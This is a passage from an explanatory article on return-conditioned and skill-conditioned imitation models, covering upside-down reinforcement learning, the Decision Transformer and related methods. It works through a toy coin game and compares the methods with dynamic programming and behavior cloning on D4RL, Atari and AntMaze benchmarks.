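# Asking imitation models for high performance: return-conditioned and skill-conditioned sequence models

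## What does it mean to ask an imitation model for a high score?

Return-conditioned and skill-conditioned models are machine-learning models that learn to imitate recorded behavior and take a desired level of performance as part of their input. A chess model, for example, takes the moves so far and a playing strength, and predicts the move that a player of that strength would make. A model for a video game or a robot takes the current situation and a score, and predicts what came next in the records that ended with that score. The training data includes both good and bad records. After training, the user enters a high score or rating, and the model often performs better than the average of its data, even though it has only learned to predict.

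The approach falls between two branches of machine learning, supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a model trains on examples that come with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program isn't given the right answer and has to find out by trial which actions bring more reward.

### A small game

Suppose a player stands at a fork and can go left or right. Each road has two stops, and the player finds either five coins or nothing at each stop. The game ends after the second stop. The fork and the stops are *states*, the choice of road is an *action*, and the coins found at a stop are a *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one game, or episode, so here it is 0, 5 or 10. The *return-to-go* is the sum of the rewards still to come. A player who finds coins at both stops has a return-to-go of 10 at the fork and 5 after the first stop. A *policy*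 is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as going left at the fork with probability 3/4.

Suppose a record contains 100 games. A beginner played 75 and always went left, while an expert played the other 25 and always went right.

| Road | Games | Ended with 0 | Ended with 5 | Ended with 10 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 75 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 4 |
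| Right | 25 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 8 |

The mixture of players behind a record is its *behavior policy*. Here it goes left with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25.

Learning a good policy from such a record, without playing further games, is *offline reinforcement learning*. It is often needed. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that a hospital cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a firm may want to use ten years of transaction logs to set better prices. The established tools are *dynamic programming methods* such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action from the values of the states it leads to, then choose the action with the highest estimate. At the fork, they would estimate 4 for left and 8 for right, and go right every time.

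Their weak point is actions that are missing from the data. If the fork had a third road that nobody ever took, a neural network would still estimate a value for it. If that estimate happened to be 20, the method would pick the third road, and no data would correct the mistake. These errors compound over a long episode because the estimate for each step is used to compute the estimate for the step before it. Many current methods therefore deliberately lower their estimates where data are thin, a principle Rawat calls pessimism.

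*Behavior cloning* avoids the problem by ignoring rewards. It trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state, so the clone reproduces the average of its data. A perfect clone of the 100 games goes left three times in four and earns 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5 coins on average, more than the beginner and fewer than the expert. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that fits a group of players exactly has the average of their move probabilities, hence the average of their scores, and so cannot beat the best of them. The proof assumes that every player contributes equally in every position and that the model samples its moves from the probabilities it learned. A policy that always takes the most likely move instead can be better than any of the players in chess, but at this fork it is worse than the clone because most of the recorded games go left.

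### What the extra input changes

Return-conditioned models are trained like behavior cloning, but with one extra input, the return that followed each recorded decision. The model predicts the action from the state and that return. A game that ended with no coins is therefore a correct example of how to end with no coins, even though it is a poor example of how to collect them. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) builds its method on this observation, which lets every episode serve as correct training data for some score. At test time the return is not yet known, so the user supplies a *target return* instead. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) named this family of methods *return-conditioned supervised learning*.

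With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, such a model learns the probability of each action given the state and the return. Bayes' rule shows what that probability is. Write β(a | s) for the behavior policy's probability of action a in state s, and g for the return. The chance that a recorded player in state s takes action a and then ends with return g is

P(a and g | s) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a).

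The request restricts attention to the games that ended with g. Dividing by their share of all games from that state, P(g | s), gives the conditioned policy:

**π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).**

Brandfonbrener and colleagues interpret this as re-weighting the behavior policy. The fraction is how often return g follows action a in a given state, divided by how often g follows that state overall. The action becomes more likely than it was in the data if the fraction is above one, and less likely if it is below one. The numbers at the fork are as follows.

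| Target return | P(target) after left | P(target) after right | P(target) overall | Model goes right | Average return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 6 |

Given the high target, the model goes right with probability 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.5, twice the rate in the record. It behaves like the plain clone when given the middling target, because five coins are equally likely on both roads. With the low target, it always goes left.

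A request for 10 coins therefore earns 6 on average. That beats the clone's 5, but always going right would earn 8. The request falls short because the beginner got lucky going left in 15 of the 30 games that ended with 10 coins, and the formula counts those games in full. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) notes that imitating successful episodes repeats their actions "but cannot re-create the luck".

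The formula also shows what no request can do. A third road that nobody took has β = 0, and zero times anything is still zero. This protects the model from the fantasy values that trouble dynamic programming methods, and it confines the model to actions that somebody in the record tried. (A real network only approximates the formula, so it may leak a little probability onto such actions.)

A request for a high score shifts the policy more when the actions differ more in their results. Russo gives an extreme case with two slot machines, one that pays out 49.5 percent of the time and one that pays out 50.5 percent. Each machine is played half the time in the training data. Conditioning on a payout raises the share of plays on the better machine from 50 to 50.5 percent, which raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent. That is one hundredth of the improvement available from always playing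 the better machine.

A table of counts is a sufficient model for a game as small as the fork. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) defines its version as such a count, with the number of steps left as an additional input. It illustrates this with a four-state game in which one action gives an immediate reward of 2 but leads to a forced loss of 1, while the other gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The request "2 within one step" selects the first action, "1 within one step" selects the second, and "1 within two steps" selects the first again. In larger problems, few recorded stretches exactly match a given state and request, so a neural network has to generalize from similar ones.

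### Exact returns, success criteria and skill labels

The requests so far named an exact return, but a user can also ask for success by some yes-or-no criterion. Russo calls the resulting method *success conditioning*. It imitates the actions from the episodes that met the criterion. The Bayes formula also applies here, with "success" in place of g. Brun and Sun (2026, *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*) write each action's new probability as its old probability times the success rate after that action, divided by the success rate from the state.

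A common criterion is a threshold on the return. "At least 5 coins" admits 70 of the 100 games at the fork, 25 of them on the right-hand road, so the model goes right 36 percent of the time and earns about 5.4. Schmidhuber (2019) noted in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* that a threshold gives the model more matching episodes to learn from than an exact figure does. He proposed a special input for "more than this much" and trained it by using an episode that earned some amount as an example of earning more than half of it, or more than three quarters.

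The criterion can also apply to a single action. At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025, *π\*0.6*) trained a robot model with an input that marks whether an action was better than a second network had expected, then asked the model for better-than-expected actions. The full method, which adds human corrections and rounds of practice on the robot, more than doubled the rate of work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. The method is a hybrid because the second network estimates values, which a purely return-conditioned model never does.

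A skill label describes the player instead of the episode. In chess the usual label is an Elo rating, which measures playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76 percent. The winner of each game takes points from the loser, and takes more when the ratings made the result less likely. The chess site Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. One way to imitate a chosen strength is to train a separate network for each band of ratings. The Maia chess programs that Zhang and colleagues used as opponents work this way, with one network for players rated 1100 to 1200, for example, and another for 1500 to 1600. *Skill conditioning* makes the rating an input, so a single network covers every band.

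At the fork, a model given a skill label and asked to play like the expert goes right every time and earns 8 coins, whereas asking for a return of 10 coins earned 6. A rating is based on many games, so one lucky game barely changes it. But a model given a skill label copies all the expert's habits, including mistakes. If the expert had gone left in one game out of five, the model would too.

### From upside-down reinforcement learning to the Decision Transformer

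*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) traces the idea of solving reinforcement learning by repeated supervised learning to Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and Peters and Schaal in 2007, whose methods gave well-rewarded actions more weight in training. Dayan and Hinton's method handled only problems with a single state, and Peters and Schaal's handled only immediate rewards. Srivastava and colleagues quote Barto and Dietterich's 2004 verdict on turning reinforcement learning wholly into supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this."

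In 2019 several groups moved the reward from the weights to the input. Schmidhuber called his proposal upside-down reinforcement learning because it reverses the usual methods, which predict the score from the action. His model takes the score as an input and predicts the action. A typical command was "get so much reward within so much time". Srivastava and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, reported the first experiments, and Kumar and colleagues at Berkeley published a closely related method at about the same time. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) defined the same quantity, the probability of an action given the return that followed, but used it to measure how much an action had contributed to a result rather than to choose actions.

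The 2019 methods alternated between training and collecting new episodes. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to fixed datasets and used a transformer, the network architecture behind large language models. In one example, a player moves around a map of connected points and receives a reward of −1 for every step until reaching a goal. They trained a model only on random walks, asked it for the highest returns it could generate, and got shortest paths. They compared the target return to a prompt that selects which "skill" to query, and wrote in their abstract that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions".

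The dispute is over whether requesting a high score turns an imitator into an optimizer. At the fork, asking for 10 coins raised the average from 5 to 6, even though the model never compared the two roads, but it did not produce the better policy. On the map of random walks, where chance does not affect the result of a step once the player has chosen it, the same kind of request produced the best route.

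The other open question is what happens when the requested score is higher than any in the data. If the request at the fork is for 15 coins, P(g | s) is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined, but a neural network still produces an action. Schmidhuber hoped that it would extrapolate to commands such as "get even more reward within even less time", and Srivastava and colleagues gave the example of someone who has hit a ball a few times and can infer that hitting it harder will send it faster. Rawat objects that training does nothing to constrain the model's behavior so far outside its data. Both questions also bear on whether an imitator prompted with a high score carries the dangers that researchers attribute to systems built to maximize one.

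## How do upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer turn a request into actions?

In upside-down reinforcement learning, a request consists of a desired return and a *horizon*, the number of steps allowed for earning it. Srivastava and colleagues call this pair a command. Their model, the *behavior function*, takes the current state and a command and outputs a probability for each action. In training, the return in a command is one that was obtained in some episode, whereas Q-learning predicts an average over everything that might happen.

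Any stretch of a finished episode can serve as a training example, so nobody has to write commands by hand. The reward collected during the stretch becomes the desired return, its length becomes the horizon, and its first action becomes the correct response. In an episode of four steps with rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 1, the first action is a correct response to "1 in one step", "1 in two steps", "3 in three steps" and "4 in four steps". The later actions supply six more examples, for a total of ten. Counting the same way, Schmidhuber gets about half a million examples from a single run of 1,000 steps.

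Srivastava and colleagues used only the stretches that run to the end of the episode. That leaves four examples here: "4 in four steps", "3 in three", "3 in two" and "1 in one". This discards a lot of data, but their tasks only required a high total by the end, and the network had fewer kinds of command to learn. Training then raises the probability the network gives to each recorded action.

To act, the program samples an action from the network's probabilities, then subtracts the reward it receives from the desired return and one from the horizon. It also caps the desired return at an estimate of the highest return possible in the environment. Without the cap, a penalty could raise the desired return above that estimate, since subtracting −5 adds 5.

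Getting the network to use the command was difficult. When Srivastava and colleagues appended the command to the state, results were so inconsistent that they struggled to find good settings. They had more success with designs in which the command multiplies the signals inside one layer, which makes it hard for the network to ignore. One model trained this way on a simulated moon landing earned returns that had a correlation of about 0.98 with the requested ones.

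### The Decision Transformer's sequence

The Decision Transformer has no horizon input. Each return-to-go covers everything up to the end of the episode, and the model gets the step number instead. Chen and colleagues write an episode as one long sequence that repeats return-to-go, state, action. The four-step episode above becomes:

4, s₁, a₁, 3, s₂, a₂, 3, s₃, a₃, 1, s₄, a₄

The return-to-go is the total of future rewards, so a user can make a request by setting it to the total they want. A sequence of plain rewards would describe only the past and leave no place for a request.

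The network's input is the last K steps, each with a return-to-go, a state and an action, for 3K entries in total. K was 20 for the simulated walking robots and 30 for most of the Atari video games. Separate layers convert returns, states and actions into vectors of equal length, and the model adds a vector for the step number to all three entries of a step. A transformer then processes the sequence under a mask that lets each position use only itself and earlier positions. The output at the position of s₃ is the prediction for a₃, so it can depend on the current return-to-go, the current state and the earlier steps in the window, but not on a₃ itself.

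The training loss measures error in the predicted actions only. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns and found no improvement. For a choice among separate actions, such as joystick moves, the loss falls as the model gives the recorded action a higher probability. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions, so the best prediction is the average of the actions recorded for the same input. Schmidhuber gives an example where this average fails. An agent can steer left (0) or right (1) around an obstacle, and both have earned the same high reward equally often. The average, 0.5, steers it straight into the obstacle. Earlier steps in the window can help if they already show a swerve to one side.

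### Four steps of the loop

At test time the user supplies the first return-to-go, and the program updates it after every reward. Suppose the coin game has four stops, each with five coins or nothing. The player chooses a road before each stop, and the user asks for 15 coins.

| Step | Return-to-go in the input | Coins found | Left for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
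| 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

At step 4, the full input is 15, s₁, a₁, 10, s₂, a₂, 10, s₃, a₃, 5, s₄. With K = 2, it would be 10, s₃, a₃, 5, s₄. Upside-down reinforcement learning would use the commands "15 in four steps", "10 in three", "10 in two" and "5 in one" over the same game.

The subtraction only updates the request and does not make the coins appear. If the third stop had been empty, the entry for step 4 would have been 10. The last stop holds at most 5, so no recorded game would match that entry. During training, every return-to-go in the window equals the reward the episode went on to collect, but at test time this is true only if the remaining reward arrives. For networks with memory, Schmidhuber instead proposed rewriting the earlier commands to match what happened, so that the network always acts as if it had achieved everything it was told to.

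### Shortest paths from random walks

The shortest-path example from the first section sets the return differently. Chen and colleagues randomly generated a map of 20 points joined by one-way connections. The state is the player's current point, and the action is the point to move to next. If no connection leads there, the player stays put. The reward is −1 per step, so a return-to-go of −3 means the goal is three steps away along the recorded route. The training data were 1,000 random walks of ten steps each.

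The user doesn't know the length of the shortest path, so they can't name the right target. Chen and colleagues therefore trained this model to predict returns as well as actions. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible return, and the program multiplies these probabilities by weights that favor short paths. With walks of ten steps, a path of length k gets the weight (11 − k)¹⁰. A two-step path thus gets (9/7)¹⁰, or about 12 times, the weight of a four-step path. If the model gives four-step paths ten times the probability of two-step paths, the two-step path still comes out slightly ahead. A return with zero probability stays at zero whatever its weight. The program picks a return from the result, and the model then predicts the action that goes with it.

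The generated paths were close to the shortest possible lengths. In many cases one of the random walks already contained the shortest route, and the model only had to reproduce it. But 15.8 percent of the generated paths did not appear in any single walk. The model had joined pieces of different walks, which researchers call *stitching*.

A small case shows how the choice of return makes this possible. Suppose one walk goes from the start to A, then D, then E, then the goal, and another goes from F to A and straight to the goal. The best recorded return from the start is −4, and it leads to A. The ordinary loop would now add back the step just paid for and enter −3, which points to the long way round through D. Choosing a fresh return at A lets the −1 from the second walk win, and the player goes straight to the goal. (The input also includes the −4 from one step earlier, and a model that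 had learned the arithmetic perfectly would allow only −3 at A. So this kind of stitching depends on the model generalizing loosely across walks.)

The setting made the task much easier. Moves never fail, so a return of −2 from a point means that a two-step route exists and will work again. The map is small, so 10,000 recorded moves give an average of 500 per point. Good routes are also common in the data. If every point had two exits, a random walk would take any particular three-step route one time in eight. For a fifty-step route, the chance would be about one in 10¹⁵, so almost all of the path would have to come from stitching.

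Chen and colleagues used the preference for short paths only in this experiment. In the others, the user sets a target return at the start and the program subtracts each reward from it as it is received. The example therefore shows what an imitation model can do when combined with a search for the highest plausible return, which the standard Decision Transformer does not include.

### What the history is for

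Chen and colleagues tested how much the context helps by cutting it to a single step. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100, the score on the Atari game Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and the score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5. Qbert fell only slightly, from 15.1 to 13.6. They averaged only three training runs per game, and the Breakout runs varied widely, but the drops in Breakout and Pong are large.

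This seems odd, because the state in these games already combines several recent video frames, which is normally enough to choose a move. The Decision Transformer paper hypothesizes that the context identifies which policy is acting. The data came from a program that was still learning, so they mix clumsy early play with skilled later play. At the fork in the first section, for example, if the input included a few earlier moves that only the expert would make, a well-trained model would go right every time, whatever return the user requested. History can therefore provide some of the same information as the requested return, and it can also make the model ignore that return.

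The ablation doesn't test that hypothesis directly, since a longer window could also help by revealing motion that the combined frames miss. Some evidence suggests that mixed data don't always require context. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) trained Decision Transformers with a context of one step on data from several stages of another program's training. The models still succeeded about 86 percent of the time on two simulated robot-arm tasks.

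The earlier returns-to-go in the window seem to matter least. The difference between two successive ones is a past reward, and in the standard theory past rewards add nothing to what past states and actions already reveal. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid all but the latest return-to-go, and scores on nine simulated-robot datasets changed by at most 1.5 points. They then removed the returns from the sequence and used the latest one to rescale the transformer's output just before the action prediction. That raised the score on one dataset from 68.3 to 99.4, although most of the gains were much smaller. The new way of feeding in the request probably explains most of the improvement, since hiding the earlier returns changed so little, though Wang and colleagues attribute the original model's weaker results to those redundant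 returns. The new method resembles the multiplying layer that Srivastava and colleagues needed in 2019.

### The same idea without a transformer

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) removed both the history and the transformer in *RvS*, short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". Their model is a plain feed-forward network with two hidden layers that takes only the current state and a description of the desired outcome. In one version, the outcome is the average reward per step over the rest of the episode. This combines the two numbers of an upside-down command into one, so "10 in two steps" becomes 5 per step. If an episode ends early, the missing steps count as zero reward. In the other version, the outcome is a goal, a state that the recorded player reached later in the same episode.

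On the simulated walking robots, the reward version averaged 54.7 and the Decision Transformer 57.0. Rawat takes such results to suggest that the performance comes from conditioning on the requested return rather than from the transformer. That seems right for these tasks, because the state lists the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, so the history adds little information. But Emmons and colleagues didn't test Atari games, where cutting the context hurt performance most. Chen and colleagues mention that a feed-forward network did worse than the transformer on those games.

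The simple network also needed careful tuning. Emmons and colleagues appended the outcome to the state, which had failed for Srivastava and colleagues. They made it work partly by using larger networks than is usual in reinforcement learning. A single network has to store both good and bad behavior, with one policy for each possible request. Emmons and colleagues also found that prediction error on held-out data predicted results poorly. In a simulated kitchen, settings with nearly identical error differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4.

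In *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?*, Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues (2022) kept the sequence but replaced the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one entry at a time. In balancing a simulated rotating pendulum, the LSTM scored 5.93 and the transformer 0.46, against 5.95 for the expert who supplied the data. Changing the requested return had no visible effect on either model. This may be partly because expert data contain little variation to learn from. In one of their datasets, every episode scored exactly 1,000, so a model couldn't learn from it how to respond to different requested returns.

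The content of the request can matter more than the choice of network. In a set of mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, Emmons and colleagues measured an average score of 19.8 for the Decision Transformer and 25.6 for their own network when the request specified a return. Their network scored 53.5 when the request specified the location of the goal instead, but this requires the user to know where the reward is.

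## How well does the method perform, and does it do more than copy the best episodes?

The early case for return conditioning rested mainly on four experiments by Chen and colleagues, which compared the Decision Transformer with behavior cloning and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a dynamic programming method that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. The Decision Transformer did well in all four. Later work reversed the result against CQL in the largest experiment, finding that CQL performed better, and a much simpler method matches many of the other results.

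### The 2021 results

The largest experiment used D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Three simulated robots, called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, earn rewards for running forward. Random behavior scores 0 and an expert program scores 100. Each robot has three datasets. The medium data come from one partly trained program that scores about a third as much as the expert. The medium-replay data hold everything a program did while it was learning to reach that level, and the medium-expert data are half medium and half expert. Averaged over the three robots, the scores were:

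| Dataset | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Medium-replay | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| Medium-expert | 100.8 | 90.7 | 58.7 |
| All nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 47.7 |

(The paper prints 46.4 as the average for cloning, but that figure includes a fourth task, Reacher.)

On the medium data, asking for a high return did not improve on cloning. A single program played all of those episodes, so the better ones presumably contain much the same behavior as the worse ones. Asking for a high return helped a great deal on the two mixed datasets, which contained both good and bad play for the model to distinguish.

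Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores from its original paper. When Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) ran both methods themselves in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, the Decision Transformer lost its lead, averaging 77.5 to CQL's 83.6. Most of the change came from the medium-replay data, where CQL's score rose from 40.5 to 78.4.

The Atari experiment used only 500,000 of the 50 million moves that a program had made while learning. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the Decision Transformer beat CQL on Breakout (267.5 against 211.1), came close on Pong (106.1 against 111.9) and scored far lower on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2). Both scored below 3 on Seaquest. Chen and colleagues also trained the same network without the returns, so that it only imitated the recorded moves. This clone scored 138.9 on Breakout and 85.2 on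 Pong, and slightly beat the Decision Transformer on Qbert. Asking for a high return therefore roughly doubled the Breakout score, although the Decision Transformer's three training runs on that game had a standard deviation of 97.5. It made no clear difference on Qbert or Seaquest.

Key-to-Door tests whether a method can connect an early action with a late reward. The player starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the player took the key at the start. Random play succeeds 3.1 percent of the time. After training on 10,000 episodes of random play, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 percent of the time, CQL 13.3 percent and the plain clone 1.6 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute CQL's failure to the distance between the key and the reward. In this test, the Decision Transformer received the whole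 episode as input, so its input also showed whether the player had taken the key.

The last experiment moved all of an episode's reward to its final step. The return-to-go then stays the same throughout the episode and works as a label for the whole of it. On the Hopper medium-expert data, the Decision Transformer's score fell from 107.6 to 107.3 and CQL's from 111.0 to 9.0. On medium-replay, the Decision Transformer's score fell from 82.7 to 78.5 and CQL's from 48.6 to 2.0. Bhargava and colleagues repeated the test on all nine datasets and found a smaller drop for CQL. Its average fell by about half, from 83.6 to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer's stayed almost the same, at 76.6.

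CQL has to carry the final reward back through the episode one estimate at a time, which gets harder as the delay grows. Bhargava and colleagues also note that dynamic programming assumes a reward depends only on the current state and action, and that a final reward for everything the robot did earlier may break this assumption. Some of CQL's collapse could therefore come from the way the experimenters delayed the reward.

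### Does it only copy the best episodes?

A model asked for a high return might simply imitate the best episodes in its data. To test this, Chen and colleagues introduced *percentile behavior cloning*, which ranks episodes by return and imitates only the top share.

In the fork example from the first section, a model trained to imitate only the 30 games that ended with 10 coins goes right half the time, as does a model asked for 10 coins. In longer games the results can differ, because the return-to-go counts only reward from the current step onward, while the filter selects episodes by their total return. The filter also leaves less data to learn from.

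Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with behavior cloning on eight datasets, the medium and medium-replay data for the three robots and Reacher. Cloning the best 10 percent of the data averaged 56.7, the best 25 percent 52.7, the best 40 percent 49.4 and all of it 39.5. The paper reports an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, but the eight scores in its table average 54.9. Cloning the best 10 percent beat the Decision Transformer on five of the eight datasets, including Reacher medium-replay, where it scored 33.1 to the Decision Transformer's 18.0. On Hopper medium-replay, the Decision Transformer led by 82.7 to 70.6.

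Filtering did equally well on Key-to-Door, where a model trained to imitate only the successful episodes reached 95.1 percent. The theory predicts this, because when an episode can return only 0 or 1, asking for a return of 1 selects the same examples as keeping only the episodes that returned 1.

Chen and colleagues defended the Decision Transformer by arguing that percentile cloning isn't realistic, because finding the best share of episodes to keep requires trying several in the environment. But choosing a target return for the Decision Transformer raises the same difficulty. Omori and colleagues also showed that the share needs little tuning. They kept the best 10 percent of episodes on all nine D4RL locomotion datasets, in the version with delayed rewards, and averaged 78.2 against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer. Percentile cloning scored higher on seven of the nine, although several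 of the margins were much smaller than the variation between training runs. On the two robot-arm tasks from the last section, a clone of the successful episodes succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the Decision Transformer and 45 percent for a clone of all the episodes. The clone of the successful episodes was a plain feed-forward network with half as many parameters as the Decision Transformer, and it trained in about a third of the time.

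Filtering does much worse on Atari:

| Game | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All data | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 | 267.5 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 106.1 |
| Qbert | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Seaquest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The best 10 percent here is only about 50,000 moves, and the network has to learn to play from screen images. In every game, even a plain clone of all the data beat a clone of the best 10 percent. The network can still learn from poor play in Breakout how the ball bounces and how the paddle moves. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue more generally that return conditioning should beat filtering when low-return episodes contain useful information about how to act.

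Results on D4RL give weak evidence for the same effect. When Omori and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on only the best 10 percent of episodes, its average score fell from 75.4 to 72.9. Bhargava and colleagues started with the best episodes of a dataset and gradually added worse ones. The Decision Transformer's score never fell as the data grew, whereas a plain clone did best with the top 20 to 40 percent and got much worse with more.

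The model learns from every episode while still favoring the behavior of the better ones, which filtering cannot do. This matters most when data are scarce. With plentiful data, cloning the best tenth of the data gets about the same scores, so the D4RL results are not evidence that the model learns a better policy than its good episodes already contain. The Atari comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a clone trained first on all the data and then on the best part of it. That clone would also learn from the poor episodes, without needing a requested return.

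### Which method suits which data?

Copying good episodes can't work if there are hardly any to copy. D4RL's AntMaze datasets, for the four-legged robot's mazes from the last section, are close to that case. The robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and it moved so erratically in the recorded episodes that a good policy requires stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tuned and compared two dynamic programming methods, two return-conditioned methods and two kinds of cloning on these mazes. The dynamic programming methods did far better than the others, and return conditioning failed almost completely in the larger mazes.

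Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, give scores for six of these datasets. One of the methods is Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which estimates values using only actions that occur in the data. Averaged over the two datasets for each size of maze, the scores are:

| Maze | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL | Lei and colleagues' variant |
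|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 62.5 | 74.3 | 81.8 | 73.7 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 75.8 | 81.0 | 50.4 |
| Large | 0.0 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 34.2 |

The variant in the last column replaces the return-to-go with an estimate of how valuable an action is. At test time, it predicts the highest value that the data support from the current state and conditions on it. This makes up much of the shortfall, though IQL still performs better in every size of maze.

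The AntMaze results also limit what the delayed-reward experiment can show. The reward in AntMaze is just as rare, yet CQL does well in the medium mazes, so a late reward is evidently not enough to make dynamic programming fail. It helps that the reward in AntMaze depends on the robot's current position, whereas in the altered Hopper data it depends on everything the robot did before.

Return conditioning sometimes performs best. In one D4RL task, a robotic hand manipulates a pen, and the human dataset contains only 25 episodes of fairly good but imperfect play. The Decision Transformer did best on this dataset in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' comparison. One of the two dynamic programming methods was highly unstable, probably because so few episodes cover only a small part of what can happen. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, dynamic programming performed about as well as the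 Decision Transformer.

Bhargava and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer had a large advantage on robot-arm data generated by a learning program. Even with frequent rewards, it succeeded 89.6 percent of the time, against 57.2 percent for plain cloning and 35.2 percent for CQL. But plain cloning did best when people had controlled the robot. On demonstrations by one experienced operator, it succeeded 91.3 percent of the time, against 83.1 percent for the Decision Transformer and 45.6 percent for CQL. On demonstrations by the least skilled operators, the rates were 59.5, 52.4 and 5.8 percent, in the same order.

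One likely reason is that the human data give a fixed reward at the end, so a clumsy demonstration gets the same reward as a smooth one and the return is a poor measure of quality. Bhargava and colleagues suspect that the datasets, with 200 to 300 demonstrations each, were also too small for a transformer. Their results changed again when they added an equal amount of random behavior to the data. The clone's performance fell the most, and the Decision Transformer became the better choice.

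The amount of good data matters too. CQL reached its highest D4RL score with about the best 5 percent of the episodes, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20 percent. CQL also held up better when it was trained on low-quality data and tested with strong random disturbances to the robot's actions. On Atari, however, five times as much data multiplied the Decision Transformer's average score by 2.5, though adding parameters without adding data did not help.

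### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best recent variants on these benchmarks are hybrids. They keep the requested return as an input and add a learned *Q-function*, which estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, compiled scores for many of them and added their own method, Q-Align DT. The table below gives averages over the nine locomotion datasets and over four AntMaze datasets, two small and two medium. (For the original Decision Transformer's locomotion score it uses Chen and colleagues' figure, because Yang and Zhang list one dataset at 79.4 instead of 66.6.)

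| Method | Uses a Q-function | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | No | 74.7 | 30.6 |
| DC, a version with convolutions | No | 82.2 | 56.1 |
| IQL | Yes | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| QT | Yes | 89.8 | 78.8 |
| QCS | Yes | 90.3 | 81.5 |
| Q-Align DT | Yes | 95.2 | 82.9 |

QT and QCS train the model both to imitate the data and to favor actions to which the Q-function assigns high values. Q-Align DT uses its Q-function less directly. During training, it slightly changes the requested return and penalizes the model if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. The hybrids score higher than the original, but QT and QCS match low and middling requested returns less closely.

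In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a better way of choosing the requested return, first without a Q-function and then with one. At every step, their method estimates the highest return that the data support from the current state and asks for that, much as in the shortest-path example. This alone raised the Decision Transformer's locomotion average from 74.7 to about 76.5. When they also used QT's way of training with a Q-function, the average rose to about 85.

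The better request helped a simple feed-forward network more, raising its average to 67 from the 58 it scored with the best of three fixed targets. It barely helped that network in the medium-sized mazes, where scores stayed below 1. So most of the improvement over the original Decision Transformer, at least in this comparison, came from estimating values, the step return conditioning was meant to avoid. On AntMaze, Q-Align DT takes its Q-function from IQL.

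Changes to the architecture also help, as DC's scores show. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SlimDT, which mixes the return into the state representation and so shortens the sequence by a third. It averages 104.9 on the medium-expert data, compared with 100.8 for the original Decision Transformer. Those datasets leave little room for improvement, since an expert scores 100 and CQL reaches 101.9 in the same table.

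These tables are weaker evidence of how pure dynamic programming compares today. Their main entries for it, CQL and IQL, date from 2020 and 2021, and the results depend on who runs them. Bhargava and colleagues measured 83.6 for CQL, which is higher than both IQL's 76.5 and DC's 82.2.

### Quality labels for code and text

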